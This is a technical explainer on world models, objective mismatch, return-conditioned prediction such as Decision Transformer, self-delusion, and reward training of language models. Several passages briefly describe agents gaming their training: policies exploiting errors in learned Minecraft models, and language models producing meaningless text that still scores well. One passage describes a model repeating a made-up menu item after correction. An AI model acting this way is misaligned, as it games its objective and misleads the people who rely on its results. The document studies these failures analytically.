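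Trained policies can exploit a model in the same way. Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks inside several learned models of Minecraft. In the large version of a model called Oasis, the player could complete only five. After the player placed a few blocks, the model tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built. A policy trained to build walls in this model might learn to place three blocks and wait for the model to add the rest. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, but items in the inventory sometimes changed over time, which a policy looking for diamonds could conceivably exploit.

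Both Dreamers have features that limit the damage. DreamerV3 imagines only short sequences, which gives errors less time to accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time gets 15 steps in a row right 86% of the time, but 333 steps only about 4% of the time. But the agent then has to rely on its critic for anything further ahead, and the critic can also be wrong. Hafner and colleagues found that a newly created reward predictor or critic sometimes predicted large rewards at random, which delayed learning, so they made both start by predicting zero.

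Dreamer 4 can't test its plans in the real game during training, so the third phase instead penalises the policy for moving away from the one that imitates human players, with a weight of 0.3. The penalty keeps the policy mostly in situations that resemble the recordings, where the world model's predictions are more reliable. It also makes the policy less likely to find strategies that no human player would have tried, even ones the model correctly predicts would work.

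## Architectures that train the world model to serve the goal

A protected world model learns to predict whatever is in its data, including much that is irrelevant to the agent's goal. Some engineers consider this wasteful and instead train the world model to be useful for the goal. Their main evidence is that an agent can perform worse with a world model that predicts better.

### Objective mismatch

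Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A designer who trains the model only for accuracy assumes that better predictions will lead to better plans.

Lambert and colleagues tested this assumption on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the cheetah. Models that predicted an expert's movements more accurately tended to earn more reward. But when they measured accuracy across the whole range of possible situations, they found no clear relationship between accuracy and reward.

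They also took a model that earned 176 points on the cart task and searched for small changes that would lower its reward without making its predictions worse. They changed only the last layer, which has about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the probability the model assigned to its test data rose slightly. The altered model led to much the same plan as the original except at one moment, when a slight prediction error had a large effect on the cart. This shows that a model can predict accurately and still lead to poor control, though ordinary training doesn't search for such models.

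Mismatch is less of a problem in system identification, where engineers try to collect enough data to make the model accurate everywhere. A learning agent has less data, mostly from states its current policy visits, so it matters more where the model is accurate. Lambert and colleagues gave transitions more weight in training the closer they were to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but models trained only on points very close to the path did worse because they failed when the cart strayed from it. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find.

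### A model with room for one feature

Limited capacity can cause a mismatch even with unlimited data. Suppose a delivery robot sees a screen each morning, which shows one of eight adverts at random, and a light, which warns of ice on the bridge. The light is on 1.3% of the time. Recording the advert takes 3 bits, while recording the light takes only 0.1 bit on average.

If the robot's model has room for only one of these, training it to reconstruct what the robot sees will favour recording the advert, because that leaves an error of 0.1 bit per morning, while recording the light leaves 3 bits.

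Now suppose the robot always delivers its parcel on time if it crosses the bridge when there is no ice, but slides into the river if there is ice, a loss equal to 100 parcels. If it takes the road, it delivers on time on 60% of days. A robot that doesn't know about the ice should always take the road, for an average of 0.6 parcels. A robot that knows what the light shows can take the bridge whenever the light doesn't signal ice and average 0.99, so its model is much more useful despite having 30 times the prediction error.

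Zhu calls a representation *control sufficient* if an agent that uses it can do as well as one that uses its entire history. For this robot, the light is control sufficient and the advert isn't.

Adding reward prediction to the loss doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the records come from a robot that crossed the bridge every day, knowing about the light also removes 0.1 bit of uncertainty about the reward. Reward prediction would need more than 29 times the weight of reconstruction for the model to record the light. A model with room for both features could record both. Large networks can often record the important details along with the irrelevant ones, which may be why DreamerV3 can rely mostly on reconstruction.

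### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model has to get right if an agent will use it only to estimate values. A value function $v$ gives each state a number, such as the reward the agent can expect from there on. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, a planner repeatedly applies the *Bellman operator*,

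$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state and averages over what might happen. A model is *value equivalent* to the true world, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ gives the same results:

$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V.$$

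If $\mathcal V$ includes a policy's true value function, the model will evaluate that policy correctly. The true operator leaves this function unchanged, so the model's operator does too, and it leaves no other function unchanged.

Suppose the courier who takes the road reaches the customer's front door on time on 30% of days, reaches the back door on time on another 30%, and gets stuck in traffic on the other 40%. Reaching either door on time is worth 1 and getting stuck is worth 0. A model that predicts the front door on 60% of days and never predicts the back door is value equivalent, because it gives the road the correct value of 0.6. A model in which the courier always ends up in some state worth 0.6 is also value equivalent.

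If the customer then starts paying only for deliveries to the front door, the road is worth 0.3, but the model with no back door still values it at 0.6. To value the road correctly under both payment schemes, a model must use the true probabilities, which are 30% for the front door and 60% for the two doors combined, leaving 40% for traffic.

Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies and value functions rules out more and more models until only the true one is left. If a model of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has to be right about every action for $k$ independent value functions, it has at most $100(20-k)$ degrees of freedom under their bound. This falls from 1,900 for one function to 1,000 for ten and zero for twenty. The result fits with the theorem that one can recover an accurate model from an agent that is competent at many goals.

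They also prove that training for accuracy can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. The robot has this problem. A model that records the light would give all the right values, but training the robot to reconstruct what it sees produces the model that records the advert.

A value-equivalent model has to match the rewards and values of the real world, so training for value equivalence does not encourage wishful thinking, where the model predicts more reward than the agent will get.

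### MuZero

The best-known agent of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays board games and Atari games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes how it works. MuZero converts its observations into a hidden state. Its model predicts the reward and next hidden state for each action MuZero considers, and a value and a policy for each hidden state. MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible actions and spends most of its computation on the promising branches.

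In training, the model follows a recorded sequence of actions for $K$ steps and learns to minimise a loss of the form

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_r(\hat r_k,r_{t+k})+\ell_v(\hat v_k,z_{t+k})+\ell_p(\hat p_k,\pi_{t+k})\Big].$$

The terms compare the model's predictions with the reward $r$ the agent received, an estimate $z$ of the total reward that followed, and the action probabilities $\pi$ from the tree search. No term requires the hidden state to reproduce an image or to match the next hidden state. If MuZero controlled the delivery robot, its hidden state could omit the advert without increasing the loss.

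*On the role of planning* also tested a version of MuZero with an added loss for reconstructing observations. This version had a slightly more accurate model, but its behaviour was not qualitatively different. MuZero therefore seems to lose little by not predicting observations on the tasks it is trained for.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluates policies poorly when they are unlike those it was trained on, which limits how much planning can improve on the agent's existing policy. MuZero's learned policy partly compensates by guiding the search towards actions where the model is more accurate. Dreamer 4's penalty for moving away from human play has a similar effect.

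This weakness matters even for an agent that only ever has one goal. The value of a state depends on what the agent will do next, so the value function changes whenever the policy improves. Being near the bridge is worth little to a courier who always turns back there, but it becomes worth more once the courier learns to check the warning light. A model that is value equivalent for the old policy can therefore give wrong values for the new one.

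### Predicting the next hidden state

Rewards may also be too rare to teach the model much. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero designed to learn from much less play, adds a loss for predicting its own next hidden state. This gives the model a training signal at every step without reconstructing images.

As with DreamerV3's representation loss, the network could satisfy this one by making all its hidden states the same. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, study the loss

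$$\big\lVert P(\Phi(x_t))-\Phi(x_{t+1})\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\Phi$ turns a state into a code and $P$ predicts the next code.

Tang and colleagues identify two precautions that keep the codes from becoming identical. Training treats the target $\Phi(x_{t+1})$ as fixed, so it can't change the target to make prediction easier, and it keeps $P$ close to the best possible predictor for the current codes. The errors of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with the codes it predicts from. Training changes the codes only in response to those errors, so each change is at right angles to the existing features. The features therefore rotate without shrinking or merging. In simulations of 100 random environments, removing either precaution made the features begin to collapse.

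Under stronger assumptions, they show that the codes come to represent whatever best predicts the next state. The robot would then ignore an advert that changed at random, because it wouldn't help predict the next state, but would record one that alternated between two pictures, even if that information was useless. It would still need the reward and value losses to distinguish what is important from what is merely predictable.

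### One bound for the model and the policy

Another way to remove the mismatch is to train the model and the policy to increase the same quantity. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues have proposed doing this with a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. Suppose the payoff $R(\tau)$ from a course of events $\tau$ is always positive. Let $p_\pi(\tau)$ be the true probability of that course of events under the policy $\pi$, and $q_\pi(\tau)$ the probability according to the model. Then

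$$\ln\mathbb E_{p_\pi}[R(\tau)]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q_\pi}\big[\ln R(\tau)+\ln p_\pi(\tau)-\ln q_\pi(\tau)\big],$$

because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The left side is the logarithm of the expected payoff, which is what the agent ultimately wants to increase. The right side rewards the model and the policy for imagined success and penalises the model for imagining unlikely events. The agent doesn't know $p_\pi$, but it can estimate the penalty by learning to tell real sequences from imagined ones.

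The two sides are equal when $q_\pi(\tau)$ is proportional to $p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau)$. The best model for this objective therefore gives good outcomes more probability than they really have.

Suppose the courier earns \$9 for an on-time parcel and \$1 for a late one, and the bridge is open half the time. The expected payment for taking the bridge is \$5. With an accurate model, which assigns a 50% chance to the parcel being on time, the right side is $\ln 3$. With a model that assigns a 90% chance, the right side is $\ln 5$, the logarithm of the expected payment.

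If the courier could take a train for a guaranteed \$6, the train would score higher on the objective, since $\ln 6$ is more than $\ln 5$. But a planner that treated the 90% forecast as accurate would choose the bridge, expecting \$8.20. The optimistic forecast is harmless only if the planner also applies the penalty. Levine's version of control as inference avoids the problem by preventing the goal from changing the model's dynamics.

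### World-action models

In 2025 and 2026, many robotics researchers began to build *world-action models*, which learn to predict future observations and generate actions together. As before, the chain rule can split the joint distribution into a policy and a world model that takes the action as an input. For a task $g$, Zhu also gives the reverse order:

$$p(o',a\mid h,g)=p(o'\mid h,g)\;p(a\mid h,o',g).$$

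Here the system predicts what the robot will see and then infers the action that would lead there, a step called *inverse dynamics*. To lift a cup, a robot might first predict how the cup will look in the air and then work out how to move its arm. It can learn to predict such scenes from videos with no record of actions, but Zhu warns that it may predict a scene it can't bring about. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that neither approach is always better.

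One reason to train a network to predict images as well as choose actions is that images give it much more to learn from. Zhu points out that an action for a robot arm may be only seven numbers, while an image can have hundreds of thousands of pixel values. A network that has to predict the image may learn features that also help it choose the action.

*WA-JEPA* (An, Liang et al., 2026) describes a system that uses its predictions to revise its plan. Given recent images, the robot's state and a picture of the goal, the system proposes 25 actions in five groups. Its world model predicts an abstract representation of the scene after each group. The system compares these predictions with the goal and revises the plan three times before the robot moves.

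It learns from recorded demonstrations by minimising $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$, where

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}&=\mathcal L^{\text{rec}}_{\text{scene}}+0.25\,\mathcal L^{\text{rec}}_{\text{robot}},\\
\mathcal L_{\text{action}}&=2\,\mathcal L_{\text{final}}+0.25\,\mathcal L_{\text{earlier}},\\
\mathcal L_{\text{align}}&=0.5\,\mathcal L^{\pi}_{\text{scene}}+0.15\,\mathcal L^{\pi}_{\text{robot}}+\mathcal L_{\text{goal}}.
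\end{aligned}$$

The prediction loss measures how well the model predicts the scene and the robot's state from the actions in the demonstration. The action loss measures how far the final plan and the earlier drafts are from those actions. The alignment loss is low when the model predicts that its own final plan will have the same results as the demonstration and will reach the goal.

An and colleagues tested the system on three simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each. It succeeded in 96% of trials at pushing a T-shaped block into place (PushT), and in all trials at moving between two rooms (TwoRoom) and moving a cube (Cube). On PushT, a version without the world model and its feedback succeeded in 84% of trials. The difference is only six trials, and each figure is the best of 20 checkpoints from one training run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

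### Optimistic futures

Lu and colleagues warn that joint training may lead a world-action model to imagine overly optimistic states, which its policy then exploits. They don't measure how often this happens. They recommend training the world model to simulate accurately and the policy to choose actions. They also warn that a separately trained world model may produce convincing videos that are of little use for control.

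Learning a joint distribution does not by itself make a model optimistic. If a system is trained only to give recorded observations and actions a high probability, predicting more success than the recordings contain does not improve its training score. But the recordings may be unrepresentative. Lu and colleagues note that researchers who train robots by imitation typically discard failed demonstrations. A model trained only on good grasps may predict that a bad one will work too, as with the videos of players jumping over lava.

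WA-JEPA's alignment loss is a more direct source of false optimism. Training can lower this loss by improving the plan, or by making the world model predict success for whatever plan it gets. Both are possible because An and colleagues train the planner and the world model together, freezing only the image encoder. The prediction loss counteracts the false optimism, but only for actions like those in the demonstrations.

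They tested the predictions by carrying out the first draft and every revision of each plan in 100 new PushT cases. The predicted and actual distances from the demonstration's results had a correlation of 0.84, and plans predicted to end closer to the goal generally did. This is good evidence that the predictions are useful for comparing plans. However, the correlation would be the same if the model had a constant bias, such as predicting that every plan would end 5 cm closer to the goal than it did.

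### Joint and separate training on the same tasks

An and colleagues also compare WA-JEPA with LeWM, which learns a world model without a policy and then searches for actions that lead to the goal. They ran both on the same starting positions and goals:

| | PushT | TwoRoom | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM with search | 94% | 90% | 72% |
| WA-JEPA | 96% | 100% | 100% |

LeWM's standard search took between 0.35 and 1.05 seconds per plan, while WA-JEPA took about 0.03 seconds. For more distant goals, both systems received intermediate goals from the same set of recordings. WA-JEPA did better on TwoRoom (100% against 47%) and Cube (84% against 47%), but LeWM did better on PushT (70% against 56%).

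These results favour WA-JEPA overall, but they don't isolate the effect of joint training. WA-JEPA starts with an image encoder pretrained on other images, while LeWM trains its own. WA-JEPA also learns to imitate the demonstrated actions. A cleaner test would train the same networks on the same data and change only whether the action and alignment losses update the world model.

Comparisons between other systems have the same difficulty. DreamerV3 gets better results than MuZero on Atari games, for example, but this could also be because their networks differ or because they use their models differently. The evidence so far doesn't show that either kind of training is generally better.

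### Economy and reuse

A model that serves one goal is easiest to justify when the goal and the environment will stay the same. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often acceptable in a single task, because a model that is accurate only for the agent's usual behaviour does little harm there. Mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes and the agent has to act differently.

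A change of goal causes just as much trouble for a specialised model. Suppose an advertising company starts paying for the delivery robot to report which adverts it sees. If the robot's model has learned to record only the warning light, better planning won't help, and the model will have to learn to record the adverts. A model that already recorded both could be used for the new job immediately. Lu and colleagues make a similar point in favour of separate training, since an independent world model can later serve as a simulator for training new policies or planning new tasks.

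A designer who has some idea of what the agent will have to do can take a middle course and train the model to be right about the value functions of several likely goals. Grimm and colleagues show that such a model is also right about every weighted sum of those value functions. For example, if a courier's model gives the correct values for front-door and back-door deliveries, it will still work if the customer pays twice as much for the front door, at least for the policies it already covers. It may not help if the customer moves to another town.

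## Reaching a goal by prediction alone

A system trained only to predict records of people acting can itself act, by doing whatever it predicts those people would do next. It will then perform about as well as they did. Engineers can often get better behaviour from the same predictor by *conditioning*, which means having it predict what would come next given that the goal is reached. For example, a courier's predicted next action is more likely to be a good one if the prediction assumes that the parcel arrives on time. Training adjusts the system only for accuracy, and no part of training compares the results of different actions.

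### Decision Transformer

The best-known system of this kind comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. They start with recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, and replace each reward with the *return-to-go* $\hat R_t$, the total reward from that step to the end of the record. The result is a sequence

$$\hat R_1,\,s_1,\,a_1,\,\hat R_2,\,s_2,\,a_2,\ldots$$

A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learns to predict each action from everything before it, including the return-to-go (the total reward from that point on). To make it act, a user sets the return-to-go to the total reward they want, carries out the predicted action, lowers that target by any reward received, and repeats.

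Decision Transformer has no explicit world model. Chen and colleagues found that training it to predict states and returns as well as actions didn't improve its performance. It learns about consequences only implicitly, from which actions go with which returns.

The simplest example in "Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" is finding the shortest path through a small network of nodes, where the agent loses one point for each step until it reaches the goal. The model was trained on random walks, which were not aimed at the goal. Some of them happened to take a short route, and the model produced the shortest paths when it was prompted with the highest return available from each node.

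The system was also tested on standard benchmarks against CQL, a strong method that learns the values of actions from recordings. It was competitive with CQL on three of four Atari games, but on Qbert it scored 15 against CQL's 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On nine sets of recordings from simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100, it averaged 75, compared with 64 for CQL and 46 for plain imitation.

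Much of this may come from copying the best records. Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary imitation models on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, ranked by return. On most of the robot tasks, Decision Transformer was only competitive with the best of these models, which suggests that conditioning often works by picking out a good part of the data. The imitation models aren't a practical alternative, though, because someone has to test them in the environment to find the right percentage.

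Other researchers soon extended the idea. *RvS* (2021) combined conditioning on a return and conditioning on a goal state in one framework. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes the Trajectory Transformer, which searches among predicted continuations. It also describes a 2022 version of Decision Transformer that keeps learning from its own experience, with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conditions on several returns at once, so that a user can set a target for each objective.

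The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls *trajectory stitching* the central limitation of these systems. Suppose one courier always takes a lane to the market square in 10 minutes and then the high street for 30 minutes. Another takes 30 minutes to reach the square and then a cycle path for 10 minutes. The best route is the lane followed by the path, which takes 20 minutes, but no recorded trip follows it. If the user asks for a 40-minute trip instead, the predictor may take the lane, reach the square with 30 minutes left in its target, and choose the high street because recorded trips with 30 minutes left went that way. A planner with a map would join the two faster halves. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited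 data. The textbook also covers variants meant to do better, such as Elastic Decision Transformer.

### Conditioning on luck

Random outcomes cause a more basic error. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The people in the records chose each half the time. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor asked for a return of $g$ takes action $a$ with probability

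$$P(a\mid g)=\frac{\beta(a)\,P(g\mid a)}{P(g)},$$

where $\beta(a)$ is how often the people in the records took that action. For a return of 2, this gives

$$P(\text{gamble}\mid 2)=\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0}=1.$$

The predictor always gambles and averages 0.2, though it could have received 1 every time. Its prediction is correct because everyone who received 2 had gambled, so more data would not change its choice.

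*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) traces the error to the outcomes that conditioning leaves out. The records with a return of 2 include no losing gambles, so the gamble always wins in those records. Levine's version of control as inference avoids this mistake by holding the dynamics fixed.

A lower target would help here, since the predictor takes the safe action when asked for a return of 1. But the user then has to know the best action's average return, which is a large part of what they wanted the system to find out. In other cases no target works. Suppose couriers in another town use bicycles on 10% of days and vans on the other 90%. They are on time on 90% of bicycle days but only 10% of van days, so on-time bicycle days and on-time van days each make up 9% of all days. When asked for an on-time delivery, the predictor picks each vehicle half the time and succeeds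 on 50% of days, although always using bicycles would succeed on 90%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with this structure.

The predictor does badly because it gives the probability of an action given success, while a courier needs the probability of success given each action. Both can be calculated from the same records, but the first also depends on how often couriers already choose the action, $\beta(a)$. If the couriers followed the predictions and the predictor were retrained on their successes, the odds of choosing a bicycle would go from 1:9 to 1:1, then to 9:1 and 81:1. Repeated conditioning would therefore lead the couriers to the better vehicle, but they would then be trying actions and repeating the ones that work, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

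### When conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning does work under three conditions:

1. *Coverage*: from every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the records achieve the target return.
2. *Near determinism*: each action in each state has one usual result, and anything else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
3. *Consistency*: the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

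If each reward is between 0 and 1, the average return over $H$ steps then falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2 .$$

In a task of ten steps, with $\epsilon=0.001$ and a tenth of the records reaching the target, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one record in a thousand reaches it, the bound is about 100, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall cannot exceed 10. Unusually high returns are dangerous targets because a large share of the records with such returns may be the result of luck.

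If nothing is random after the start, $\epsilon$ is zero and the predictor achieves its target exactly. The predictor is then optimal if its target is the best possible return and some of the records achieve that return. This fits the shortest-path example. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks, including Atari and simulated robots, are also close to deterministic. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore little evidence of how well the predictor would do at tasks such as driving or conversation, where much is outside the agent's control.

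Coverage can be hard to achieve even in a deterministic world, because a single record has to show the whole good sequence. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where the number of records needed grows as $10^{H/2}$ for a task of $H$ steps, which is ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that learn values need only enough examples of the individual steps, because they can combine steps from different records.

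### Conditioning only on what actions control

The repair that Paster and colleagues propose is to condition on something that luck can't change. Let $I(\tau)$ be any property of a record $\tau$, such as its return. They prove that a predictor conditioned on $I(\tau)=z$ reliably achieves $z$ exactly when

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1})=p\big(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z\big).$$

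Knowing that the record has this property must not change how one expects the world to respond to the actions. The property "this person gambled" meets this condition, but a return of 2 does not, because knowing the return raises the gamble's estimated chance of winning from 10% to 100%.

ESPER trains one network to sort records into groups that help to predict people's actions but don't help a second network to predict the next state. It then replaces each record's return with the average for its group and trains an ordinary predictor conditioned on these averages. In the gambling example, the groups would be those who gambled, with an average return of 0.2, and those who played safe, with an average of 1. Conditioning the predictor on 1, the highest average available, produces the safe action.

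Paster and colleagues compared three methods on tasks with random outcomes, on a scale where the best possible average is 1:

| | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER still learns entirely from recordings, and its final policy comes from predicting actions. But it first has to separate what people did from what then happened to them, and estimate the average result of each kind of behaviour. In DreamerV3, a critic makes that kind of estimate. Prediction can therefore work without a separate reward-trained policy in a world with chance, but only with some of the structure that is built into decision theory.

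### Self-delusion

Luck concerns events that haven't happened yet when the agent acts. A predictor can also be wrong about facts that are already fixed, if the people it imitates knew something it doesn't.

Suppose the records come from couriers who knew whether the bridge was open. It was open half the time, and they crossed it when it was open and took the road when it was closed. The predictor has data on their routes and results but not on the state of the bridge. When a courier sets off for the bridge, the predictor infers that the bridge is open and correctly predicts that the parcel will be on time.

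Now suppose the predictor chooses the route itself, by drawing an action from its own forecast. Half the time it sets off for the bridge. If it treats this action like any other entry in the records, it calculates

$$P(\text{open}\mid\text{bridge})=\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0}=1$$

and becomes certain that the bridge is open, although it picked the route at random. It might promise the customer an on-time delivery that has only a 50% chance of happening. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this *self-delusion*.

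They resolve it by treating the system's own actions as *interventions*, a term from the theory of causation for actions set from outside, independently of their usual causes. An informed courier's choice is caused by the state of the bridge and is evidence of it. The predictor's random choice has no such cause. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent then observes, the two ways of updating are

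$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, removes the term $P(a\mid\theta)$. So after setting off, the courier still gives the bridge a 50% chance of being open, and learns whether it is open on arrival.

Ortega and colleagues show what difference this makes over time with a five-option bandit. The best option pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The imitated expert knows which option is best and chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When a deluded imitator chooses an option, it multiplies its odds that this option is best, compared with any other, by $0.6/0.1=6$. If the option then fails to pay, the odds fall by a factor of only three, so they are still twice what they were before the choice. In two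 of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the deluded imitator settled on a wrong option. An imitator that treated its actions as interventions was mostly choosing the best option by the end of all three runs.

Conditioning on success can make the delusion worse. Ortega and colleagues note that choosing a goal to condition on is itself an action, which should not count as evidence about hidden facts. In the records of the informed couriers, parcels are on time on every day when the bridge is open and on 60% of days when it is closed, or 80% of days overall. Given an on-time delivery, the chance that the bridge is open is $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%. A predictor conditioned on success will therefore head for the bridge 62.5% of the time and deliver on time on about 54% of days. It would deliver on time on 55% of days without the condition, and on 60% if it always took the road.

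The repair requires knowing what caused the actions in the records, which the records don't show. Ortega and colleagues describe a way to train a system to make the distinction. The system acts for itself while an informed expert shows what they would have done in its place, and training raises the probability the system gives to the expert's action. The expert must be present during training. They write that learning from recordings alone is an open problem, which no amount of data can solve without assumptions about what was hidden. The problem is small when observations soon reveal the hidden fact, as a "bridge closed" sign at the start of the route would.

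Language models learn from recordings of this kind. Someone who writes down what is on a menu has usually read the menu, so a model trained on such text learns that such statements are reliable. If the model then makes up a menu item, it may treat its own statement as equally reliable and repeat it even after the customer corrects it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food system keeps returning to cheeseburgers. They add that if a model's output ends up in its later training data, that output will confirm the model's errors.

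### What reward adds to a language model

Developers train most current language models in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. In the second, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek's large gains on competition mathematics came from the second stage, but they don't show whether the model learned to do anything new.

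*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this by giving *base models*, which have been through only the first stage, many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and that after reward training it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average score then rises from 5.5% to 45% with one attempt per problem, but falls from about 96% to 50% with 256 attempts.

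The tested models behaved much like this on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The rewarded models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with more. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the score for a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score for 256 attempts fell. Base models also assigned high probability to the rewarded models' solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

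A model can also get the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved on an easier test. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the rewarded model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's performance.

On this evidence, reward training works much like conditioning on success. It makes the solutions that are correct more frequent among those the model would already have produced. One version of reward training does this literally. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a method called STaR, which has the model attempt each problem, discards the attempts that fail, and trains the model to predict the rest. The basic policy gradient is nearly the same thing. For an answer $y$ to a problem $x$ with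 reward $r$, it changes the model in the direction

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Wrong answers have $r=0$ and contribute nothing, while each correct answer contributes what it would in next-token training. The two stages therefore differ more in their data than in their loss. In the reward stage, the model produces its own attempts, an external checker evaluates them, and the next round starts from the improved model. This should also reduce self-delusion, because the model learns what follows from its own steps as well as from those of better-informed writers.

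The reward stage still matters, because a base model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. The researchers could tell because they had the answers. Reward training moves part of that checking into the model, but only imperfectly. For all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the reward-trained model's score on a single attempt remained more than 40 points below the base model's score on 256 attempts.

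### Whether more reward training goes further

Yue and colleagues contrast reward training with *distillation*, in which a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model did better than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given, so it had learned solutions that the base model rarely or never produced.

They limit their conclusion to current methods. Most of their models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the tasks involved no extended interaction with an environment. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better in the end. They leave open whether much more reward training would change this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum does extend models' abilities beyond those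 of their base models.

A more controlled experiment suggests why researchers disagree. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave a model problems that chain several small calculations, each using the result of the one before. When the model had first learned from examples with two parts, reward training on problems with three to five parts extended the skill to longer chains. When it had learned the calculations only separately, the same reward training brought no improvement. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier finding that reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has. A later study, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), still calls it unclear whether models can combine skills they have learned.

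The result probably depends on how often the model succeeds before reward training begins. A model that completes a chain once in a hundred attempts will produce some successes to learn from, but if it does so once in a billion, every attempt will have a reward of 0 and the policy gradient will be zero. Random exploration has the same difficulty when a task requires a long series of correct choices. The examples with two parts may have mattered because they made the model succeed at longer chains often enough to learn from them.

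### The case for reward from the start

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* that learning to predict text first hinders a model's reasoning. They say next-token prediction lets the model exploit superficial patterns instead of learning the reasoning that produced the text, and that later reward training can't easily undo this. They published the argument at the machine-learning conference ICML as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*.

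Han and colleagues use the game of Go as their model. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from reward. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned from reward alone and surpassed it. Other things had changed between the two systems, so Han and colleagues ran their own comparison on a small board. An agent trained only on reward won every game against one that imitated strong players. It won 92% of games against an imitator that was further trained on reward with a strong penalty for departing from its earlier play, and 66% when the penalty was weaker. The penalty explains much of the difference. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both agents could end up equally good, but they argue that language models need such a penalty because they otherwise produce meaningless text that scores well.

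They also compared ways of training a small language model to recognise perpendicular vectors. The model initially scored 89% on test questions. Reward training alone raised its score to 93%, while training on questions and answers followed by reward training lowered it to 80%. In every case the model had already learned from a large body of text, so the result is evidence against one kind of fine-tuning but doesn't test the proposal itself.

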